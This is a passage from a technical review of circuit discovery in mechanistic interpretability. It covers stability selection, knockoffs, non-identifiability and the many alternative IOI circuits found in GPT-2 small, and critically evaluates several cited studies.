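Stability selection also works badly with backups. Suppose a search on the four-component example returns {A, C, D} in half of the runs and {B, C, D} in the other half. A threshold of 0.9 keeps C and D, which appear in every run, but drops both A and B. The resulting set, {C, D}, scores only 4 out of 10. The bound limits the number of false selections, but not the number of missing components.

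Researchers do not yet seem to have applied stability selection to circuits. Sign filtering in the MIB competition similarly discards edges that are inconsistent across samples, but it has no bound on errors.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate, which *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) defines as the expected share of selected variables that are false, rather than the number of false selections. If the rate is kept to 10%, a researcher who selects 100 variables can expect at most about 10 to be false.

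A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. It has the same correlations with the other variables, but no information about the output beyond what the real variables contain. The researcher fits a model such as Lasso to the real variables and their knockoffs together, and calculates

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of variable $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant variable, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are false. For a rate of 10%, the method selects every variable with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

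$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

Since the copies are random, two runs on the same data can select different sets, as *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) points out. Keeping the variables that appear most often across runs doesn't automatically preserve the guarantee, so *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses a separate procedure to combine the runs.

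Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to features of a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M. The task was to predict whether 4,096 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and selected 129 at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them may be false. To build the knockoffs, Enkhbayar modelled the activations with a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are usually zero. The test also measures whether features help predict the human labels, so a selected feature may play no part in the model's own predictions. A feature that the test leaves out isn't necessarily noise, although Enkhbayar describes the unselected 75% that way.

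Researchers don't seem to have applied knockoffs to circuits either, but the method would suit random ablation experiments. If a researcher ablates each component independently at random, a second set of random ablation decisions that is never carried out is a valid knockoff, with no need to assume normal distributions. However, a false selection would then be a component with no effect, and almost every component of a trained network has some small effect, so the guarantee would be correct but of little use.

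### From a faithful circuit to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers lack general rules for getting from such results to claims about mechanisms. They draw on similar problems in neuroscience. Their argument has six premises:

1. What researchers observe depends on how they measure it. Activation patching, for instance, gives different results with different replacements and output measures.
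2. A search over heads returns heads even if another unit would explain the behaviour better. In the prefrontal cortex, information about a task remains readable from the whole population after researchers exclude every neuron that individually responds to it. The choice of unit is therefore a hypothesis to test.
3. A network may contain information that it doesn't use.
4. An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but after permanent damage the birds recover it. The sudden loss came partly from disturbing other regions.
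5. Knowing what each component does leaves open how the components depend on one another. In mice planning a movement, activity in one half of a brain region recovered after researchers silenced it briefly, but not when they silenced both halves. This showed that each half can restore the other.
6. Some descriptions hold across training runs and models while others don't. The same algorithm may persist even though different heads carry it out.

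Hu and colleagues conclude that each step needs its own evidence, and that researchers should reconsider earlier steps, including the choice of unit, in light of later findings.

One can accept all six premises and still doubt that the field needs a general logic. Hu and colleagues don't say how much evidence is enough at any step, and a process that keeps returning to its starting point has no obvious end. A good prediction can support several steps at once, as Gao and colleagues' prediction about long nested lists did. The comparison with brains is also limited, because an experimenter can hold any part of a neural network at an exact value, which prevents the kind of compensation that complicates studies of brain damage.

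This reply is convincing against a fixed procedure, but it doesn't weaken the fourth premise. Held-out scores, removal tests and comparisons with random sets can show that a set of components matters even if nobody knows what its members compute. Gao and colleagues could make their prediction only because they had already worked out what each head in the circuit does.

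## What to conclude when several different sets pass the tests

In the four-component example, {A, C, D} and {B, C, D} both score 10. Statisticians would call the three-component circuit not identifiable, because two answers fit the evidence equally well and more evidence of the same kind can't separate them. Differences between circuits found on different samples of prompts tend to shrink as the samples grow, but this tie remains even though we know $f$ exactly for all 16 subsets. Keeping only the components that the two circuits share doesn't solve the problem, because {C, D} scores 4.

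*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper argues that ordinary statistics can reduce estimation errors but not non-identifiability. When several pathways can each produce a behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions.

Such an intervention can distinguish between two imaginary networks that have the same $f$ for every subset. In the parallel network, A and B both output 6 on every run, and a later unit takes the larger of the two. In the backup network, B reads A's output and supplies whatever is missing from 6, so B outputs 0 while A is working and 6 when A is ablated. Suppose we ablate A while holding B at its value in the intact network. The rest of the parallel network still receives 6, but the rest of the backup network receives 0. So {A,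 C, D} is the circuit the backup network normally uses, whereas in the parallel network there is no reason to prefer A to B.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. The researchers ran each subset of its neurons and connections by itself, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time.

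They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, but this step is ambiguous too. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count outputs above 0.2 as "true", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.7. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent descriptions in total, an average of 535.8 each.

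Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the two outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different places in the network.

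As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit description. These counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that included more than about 70% of the network.

The totals overstate the problem. The OR and AND descriptions of the neuron above both simplify the same three-valued response, so they don't describe two different computations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases on which the tests can tell explanations apart. The number of explanations fell as the networks had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. This suggests that fewer explanations fit a more complex behaviour.

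Some of the differences between circuits in other studies are also trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if a circuit doesn't have to be minimal, we can always make another one by adding a variable that has no effect on the output.

The problem persists in a somewhat larger network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each and a single output. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers, each of which could be combined with any valid circuit for the earlier layers.

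Networks with the same behaviour can also need circuits of different sizes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that all learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The paper reports a search for the units that carry this information, which involved swapping the activations of every possible set of units between inputs. The smallest set that passed a 90% threshold had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

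### Different circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small

For a language model, nobody can list all the circuits, but a search can look for alternatives deliberately. Chen and colleagues did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They ran DiscoGP once, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges. If $R$ is the set of edges found so far, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the network, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability that the gate of edge $e$ is open, the penalty is proportional to

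$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

In the four-component example, once the search has found {A, C, D}, B carries a lower penalty than A, so the next run returns {B, C, D}. C and D stay in as long as their contribution to the score outweighs the penalty.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit predicted the right name on every prompt, yet the two shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, the pairs had IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Without the penalty, two IOI circuits from different random seeds had an IoU of 18.5%, so changing only the seed would have led a researcher to underestimate how much circuits can differ.

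Chen and colleagues describe the overlap of 4.1% as close to chance, but it is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. The circuits are much more alike in their components than in their edges. Each uses around 70% of the components, with an IoU of 64%, so much of the difference is in how the circuits connect the same components.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search many times with several methods. Here are the results for IOI:

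| Method | What changed between runs | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | Random seed | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | Random seed and penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
| ACDC, counterfactual replacement | Order of heads within a layer | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | Order of heads within a layer | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
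| Edge Pruning, cross-entropy | Random seed | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | Random seed | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

The DiscoGP rows cover 20 runs each. Comparisons between methods are rough because adding runs can lower but not raise the number of edges that appear in every circuit. But the ACDC rows show that the result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits heads in the same layer, which is arbitrary. EAP's circuits changed when only the names in the prompts changed. This is weaker evidence that several mechanisms exist, because EAP's circuits did badly on the task and the changes may come from poor estimates.

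### The edges that all the circuits share

Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core, but their results suggest that they do. Their 20 circuits have 11 edges in common, and the expected number would be practically zero if each circuit contained a random 2.9% of the edges. These 11 edges alone are also enough to produce the right name over 90% of the time, whereas {C, D} achieves less than half of the full score.

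Chen and colleagues tested the subsets of these 11 edges and found a circuit of only three edges that is 86.7% accurate. The edges form a single path from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output. Removing these three edges from the larger circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the search excluded the three edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

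Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of the three edges is essential, partly because removing any single edge from the full network leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more. But removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, well below chance. This is hard to explain because the edges form a chain, so removing one already breaks the path. If the last edge is missing, for example, the middle one can affect the output only through the few components that come after the head.

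The other reason is that circuits without these edges do well if each has to handle only one name order. Rai and colleagues also found that circuits for one order can fail on the other, so the model may use partly different mechanisms for the two orders. A simpler explanation is that keeping the order fixed makes the task easier. If every prompt has the same order as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, and a circuit can choose it without detecting which name occurs twice. The edges could therefore be unnecessary for this easier task and still matter for IOI.

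The three-edge circuit may not be part of GPT-2 small's normal method either. Wang and colleagues had identified its only head as one that works against the right answer. In the full network, this head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. In the circuit, its query and key receive no input, so it attends equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the logit of "John" more, which favours the right answer. If this is how the circuit works, it solves the task by counting names, using a head that has the opposite effect in the full network. Prompts in which each name occurs twice would be a good test, because counting names would no longer give an answer.

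### Whether the different circuits are different mechanisms

Much of the variety in the table also seems to come from the choice of test. When Edge Pruning had to match GPT-2's whole output distribution (KL divergence) instead of only favouring the right name (cross-entropy), the lowest IoU between any two runs rose from 0.064 to 0.340. On Python docstring completion, it rose from 0.109 to 0.344. With ACDC, the edges common to all runs made up about half of an average circuit under counterfactual replacement, but 14% under zero ablation.

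Chen and colleagues attribute the more consistent Edge Pruning results to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have nothing to do with choosing a name. That may be part of the reason, but accuracy under zero ablation is also a lenient test. The right name only has to beat one other name while most of the network is missing, so many circuits could pass without resembling what GPT-2 does. A stricter loss reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since an IoU of 0.340 is still low.

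Chen and colleagues also say that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that take over after an ablation. Their tests don't establish this, because running a circuit alone shows only what it can do. In the backup network, {B, C, D} scores 10 when run alone, even though B does nothing in a normal run. To show that two circuits are both in use, one would have to intervene on each in the intact network while preventing other components from compensating.

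There is also a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to each logit, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. If the logits for all the prompts form a list of $D$ numbers, and the range of each number is divided into $q$ intervals, there are $q^D$ possible boxes. If there are more circuits of a certain size than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box, so their logits are nearly equal. If a box contains enough circuits, two of them must also have few edges in common. If the network's top answer leads by a margin $\gamma$ and each of a circuit's logits differs from the network's by less than $\gamma/2$, the circuit has the same top answer.

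The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so the argument works only for a limited number of prompts. The proof counts one edge for each of the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, which gives about $9 \times 10^{46}$ subsets. With only ten intervals per logit, two logits on 24 prompts give $10^{48}$ boxes, so no two circuits have to share one. Choosing circuits of 1,000 edges from all 32,491 raises the limit to about 970 prompts. Circuits with similar outputs may still exist beyond these limits, but the argument doesn't prove that they do.

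The proof has two further gaps. Two circuits in the same box match each other, but both could be wrong, so Chen and colleagues have to assume that the circuits also match the full network. They also assume that the edges' effects are additive, which is doubtful when a circuit removes 97% of the edges.

### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step alone.

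After this change, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B each preferred the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions, and Gemma-3-1B did on 8 of 10. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Most of the groups were larger than necessary, since one to eight neurons were enough. Two non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 successful groups in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama, and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

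Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 groups where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and treats the link as exploratory, but a simple example shows why it is plausible. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so two groups with no neurons in common can each do so. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends on the size of the lead, even though the neurons are the same.

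The neurons' effects were close to additive. A scaled sum of their separate effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. The alternative sets could therefore be different selections from a larger group of neurons that each contribute a little, rather than separate mechanisms.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how zero ablation can mislead. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. A group of neurons like this would still pass many of the usual tests. All of these experiments are small and intervene only at the last token.

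### How the researcher's choices change the explanation

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) fixed and varied seven choices researchers have to make: the method for scoring edges, the ablation, the counterfactual prompts, the evaluation measure, the size threshold, the version of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median IoU between pairs of these circuits was 0.04.

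A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement described which layers were most important and whether the circuit was small or spread out. Two circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to a spread-out set of components mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to a small set mainly in the late layers.

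Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random sets of edges. So the searches found something real about GPT-2, though two researchers could easily have reported different layers.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable despite their different edges. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.015. The circuits were therefore not versions of one procedure that makes the same mistakes.

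This is partly because a third of the circuits had only ten edges. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, so many would fail any reasonable test of faithfulness. Half of the circuits had also been chosen by how much damage removing them does, which doesn't require them to work alone. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the larger circuits, which were up to 95% accurate. This is better evidence against interchangeability, because circuits that usually gave the right name still made unrelated mistakes.

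Some of these differences arise because researchers used different ablations or output measures. Changing either one changes $f$, and the best set can change with it. Non-identifiability refers only to the differences that remain once these choices are fixed.

### Three interpretations and what each recommends

One interpretation is that the circuits are equivalent descriptions of the same computation. The best evidence comes from Makou and colleagues, who compared circuits for copying tokens in different frequency ranges, from common to rare. The circuits had different edges, but edges found for only one range also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one range could also replace those from another. The tests could have detected an advantage of about one to three percentage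 points on a circuit's own range.

To check whether the tests can detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly found different circuits with different functions in them. This result, though limited to small models, makes it more convincing that the circuits for common and rare tokens reflect the same mechanism.

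Researchers who accept this interpretation should report a family of circuits. They would repeat the search, identify the edges that most runs select, and test each circuit under the conditions used to find the others. They should also report the alternatives, because a majority vote can drop a necessary part. For the four-component example, the report would be "C and D, together with A or B". This is more useful than either circuit alone, because someone who read only about {A, C, D} might ablate A to remove its contribution of 6, but B would keep the score at 10.

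Another interpretation is that the criteria are too weak, so circuits that work differently can all pass. Two results support this. Circuits overlapped more when Edge Pruning had to match the full output distribution, and the three-edge circuit probably works by counting names. The remedy is to add stricter causal tests, such as matching all of the network's outputs, using prompts on which the candidates disagree, and intervening on intermediate steps while holding possible backups at their normal values. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should justify causally why it leaves out the remaining components.

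Stricter tests may still leave several answers. In the parallel network, no test of the components' effects can distinguish A from B, because they do the same thing. Méloux and colleagues found 159 matches for two algorithms using a demanding causal test, although their XOR network had too few inputs to rule out many of them. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have serves that purpose.

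Chen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the mechanism is distributed, with many overlapping and partly redundant parts of the network contributing to the task. On this view, researchers should stop looking for one minimal set and instead describe how the network divides the task among its parts. This interpretation fits the nearly additive effects of Yavuz's neurons, but it is less consistent with the 11 edges that appeared in all 20 IOI circuits and that do most of the task alone.

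For IOI, weak criteria are the best-supported explanation for most of the variety among circuits, because the overlap between them rises several-fold when the researcher changes only the loss. GPT-2 small also has real backups, so stricter tests are unlikely to leave only one candidate. It makes sense to apply the stricter tests first, then report every circuit that passes. A claim that the mechanism is distributed needs evidence from the intact network that many components contribute at the same time. Finding many circuits that can each work alone does not show this.
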